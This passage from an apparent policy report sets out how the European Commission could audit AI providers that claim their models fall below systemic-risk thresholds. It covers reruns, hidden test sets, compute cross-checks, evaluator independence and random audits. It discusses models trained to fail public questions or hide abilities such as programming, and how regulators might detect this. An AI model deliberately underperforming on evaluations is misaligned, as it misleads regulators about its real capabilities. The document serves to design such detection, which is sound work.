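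Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the methods the provider said it used, the regulator's score should take precedence. The company's model would then count as scoring 71%, and the gap would shrink from 13 points to 4. The Commission would not have to prove that the company had cheated.

The rule is only a proposal, and its condition about using the same methods is important. If the Commission improves the test conditions for one model, it has to do so for both. Suppose the Commission reaches 71% only by giving the company's model ten times as many tokens, and the reference model rises from 75% to 86% with the same budget. The gap is then 15 points, and the company's case is slightly stronger than before.

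The Commission should also average the scores from its runs instead of using the highest. The highest of five scores would, on average, exceed the model's typical score by more than one standard deviation between runs.

**Adding hidden questions.** A rerun cannot detect a model that has learned to fail the public questions, because the model will fail them for the Commission too. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore let the regulator use hidden test sets to check for deliberate underperformance and memorised answers. A model's score on hidden questions will be lower than its public score if it has memorised the public questions, and higher if it has been trained to fail them.

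Suppose the rerun confirms the company's score of 62%. On 500 new questions, the reference model drops from 75% to 72%, which suggests that the new questions are slightly harder or that the model had memorised a few of the old ones. But the company's model rises to 71%. The company would have to explain why the gap between the two models shrank by 12 points, which is more than three standard errors.

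The provider cannot check hidden questions for mistakes, so only the Commission can find out if an answer key is wrong. In proceedings over fines, the implementing regulation lets outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider see confidential files but not pass them on. The Commission could follow this model in rebuttal cases and let such experts inspect the hidden questions. It could also publish the questions after the decision and write new ones, although this would cost more.

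The main score should probably still come from public questions, because the company can prepare for them and challenge the result. The Commission would then check that score against the hidden set. If the two scores agree, the company has no reason to object to questions it could not see.

The Commission could use stronger elicitation to check whether the company has suppressed an entire ability, such as programming. Hidden questions would not reveal this, because the model would fail old and new questions alike. Instead, the Commission could give the model more tokens and better tools, or fine-tune it on a few hundred worked examples. That many examples would not teach a weak model much programming, but they may be enough to restore a suppressed ability. A large jump in the score would therefore be suspicious, particularly if the same examples hardly helped comparable models.

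The Commission can compare the provider's evidence with its sales claims and internal test results. A provider may tell the Commission that its model is 13 points behind the leading models in programming while its sales staff tell banks that it matches them. Sales claims are often exaggerated, so this does not prove that the model is better than reported, but the Commission should ask what the claim was based on. Internal results are more informative. Developers test their models repeatedly during training, and if a model scored 70% in April but 62% in the rebuttal, the provider should explain the difference. The Commission can request these results, and employees can report omissions through the whistleblower tool.

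The audit report should give the gap with its margin of error, list anything the testers could not examine, and record the judgements behind the result. Martino Lena points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what developers choose. In an audit, the Commission could ask the company why it stopped testing when it did.

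### Checking the training compute

The company's compute figure affects how much evidence the Commission expects, so it needs checking too. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both the parameter-based and the hardware-based estimate. The Commission could add a third based on energy use, which providers already have to document. Suppose the company's records give these results:

| Method | Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) |
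|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | 150 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.8×10^25 |
| Hardware | 10,000 chips at half their peak speed for 90 days | 3.8×10^25 |
| Energy | 30 gigawatt-hours, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling | 3.8×10^25 |

The planned run should have taken about 42 days, so the Commission would ask what the chips were used for during the other 48. Compute used to test the finished model would not count towards the threshold, but compute used to generate private synthetic data would.

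Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, and they would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The discrepancy here is just above a factor of two, which justifies asking the provider about it but not accusing the provider of non-compliance. A factor of ten is too loose a limit for rebuttals, since a model with 1.8×10^26 FLOP would be in a very different position from one with 1.8×10^25.

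All three estimates rely on the company's own records, so a company that falsified its records consistently could pass. Cloud providers are a more independent source. They know from their billing data how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. This gives an upper limit on the size of a training run, but only for the part done on that cloud provider's machines, and a developer could split the work among several cloud providers. The check is also less useful if the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same corporate group.

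About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission may be unable to compel cloud companies to hand over their records. They suggest instead encouraging developers to request the records as proof of compliance. This should work well for rebuttals, because a developer that wants an exception has a reason to request them.

### When a score does not fit the compute

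The Commission can also check compute and benchmark scores against each other. Erben and colleagues suggest using a model's performance to estimate its training compute, for example in spot checks of models that are supposedly well below the threshold. The Commission would plot the scores of many models against their known compute and look for models far from the trend.

An unusually high benchmark score for a model's declared compute is a reason to ask for records, but it doesn't prove that the declaration is false. Suppose models trained with about 2×10^25 FLOP average 140 points on a capability index, with a standard deviation of 5. A model with the same declared compute that scores 152 is 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Its developer may have left some compute out of the declaration, but may also have used better data, distilled a larger model or trained on the test questions.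 DeepSeek-V3 would have stood out as scoring high for its compute compared with Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V3's published figures give a plausible explanation.

In a rebuttal, an unusually low score deserves more attention than an unusually high one. A model that scores 128 in this example is as far below the average as the other is above it. The model may be inefficient, or the provider may have tested it badly or held back its performance. The Commission should try stronger elicitation on such models first. If our company's model scores 139, that is about what its compute would lead one to expect, and the Commission has less reason to suspect the test.

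### How much access is enough?

More access makes an audit more reliable, but it also exposes the provider's most valuable secrets. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying for its development. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires outside experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols. It also requires access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

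The Commission could match the level of access to the difficulty of the case. If the model trails by 30 points in every field and its score is in line with its compute, API access and the full test records should be enough. If the gap is small or the score looks too low for the model's compute, the Commission needs the weights. It could test them on the provider's servers, with logging switched off, so no copy leaves the building.

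Hungary wants to go further and place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, as Martino Lena reports. The AI Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long this access should last, and when a provider may delay or redact the evaluators' findings.

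Embedded evaluators could learn much more about a company's safety practices than outside testers can. Embedding them makes sense for a developer whose models are among the most advanced. But months of such access would be excessive for a provider that only wants to show that its model is weak, and might cost more than complying with the duties it hopes to avoid.

### Who should run the tests?

A provider can hire a testing company to support its rebuttal, but a tester that depends on the provider for future work has a reason to please it. The Commission can appoint its own experts under Article 92. It must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert it believes is not independent.

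A tester's contracts with other providers matter because those competitors also have an interest in the result. A tester that earns most of its income from the developer of the reference model may be reluctant to find that a smaller rival deserves an exception. But excluding everyone with such contracts could leave few experienced testers, because the leading developers are obvious customers for this work. The regulation requires the Commission to consider these ties but does not automatically disqualify testers that have them.

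The AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria include expertise in the relevant field and freedom from the provider's financial, managerial or operational influence. The system is meant for evaluators of models with systemic risk, but the Commission could also use it to decide how much weight to give a provider-funded test in a rebuttal.

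The best arrangement might be for the provider to pay and the Commission to choose the tester. This would protect the Commission's budget without letting the provider pick a friendly firm. Article 92 doesn't provide for such a fee, so for now it would have to be voluntary. A provider might agree because a result from a tester the Commission chose would be more persuasive.

### How many audits can the AI Office afford?

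The Commission could afford to do basic reruns of a provider's benchmarks. Within the cost limits that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, running six benchmarks would cost up to $6,000 and take up to 18 working days per model. At that limit, thirty rebuttals would take 540 working days, or about a year's work for two and a half full-time staff. The total could be lower, because much of the set-up would carry over from one model to the next.

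Stronger elicitation costs far more. Raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million, as in the UK study, could increase the cost of a $1,000 test to about $78,000 if the model used the whole budget. If a full audit took three experts two months, thirty audits would occupy about 15 people for a year, more than 40% of the 36-person unit. The unit also has to evaluate the most advanced models, which probably pose greater risks.

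The AI Office therefore cannot audit every rebuttal in full. It could examine the test records in every case, rerun a few benchmarks in most, and reserve the full audit for cases with small gaps or scores that look too low. It should also fully audit some of the other cases at random, so that no provider can be sure of avoiding a full audit.

Random audits deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. For a company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, the maximum fine is EUR 15 million. If the Commission audits one in five such companies and always detects cheating, a company that cheats faces an expected fine of at most EUR 3 million. A company that would save more than that by avoiding classification might cheat, though it would also consider the damage to its reputation. The Commission should audit more than one in five of the small companies that have a lot to gain.

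### Monitoring after acceptance

After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the model will usually fall further behind the leading models as they improve. The main danger is a series of upgrades that brings it close to them, because the provider has an incentive to treat each upgrade as too small to report.

The Commission could accept a rebuttal only if the provider agrees to announce every major upgrade and allow a retest. Without this condition, accepting the rebuttal weakens the Commission's powers, because it can no longer evaluate the model under Article 92 just to investigate systemic risks. It could still buy access like any other customer and rerun a few public benchmarks. Doing this twice a year would match the schedule Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for updating the basket.

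Independent testers also publish scores for many new models, and companies that build on a model may notice that it has become much more capable. If the scientific panel suspects that the model now meets the criteria for classification, it can send a qualified alert. To judge whether the reasons for an exception still held, the panel would need to know that the Commission had granted one, and why.

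Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can fine a provider for misleading it up to five years after the conduct, even if the provider already has its exception. If our company knowingly gave false information in reply to a formal request in June 2027, the Commission could fine it until June 2032. Each new request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, so the Commission could have until June 2037, or longer if a court case suspends the deadline. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens fine proceedings, if it has prima facie evidence of an infringement and sees a risk of serious damage. This could matter most if the company is about to publish the weights.
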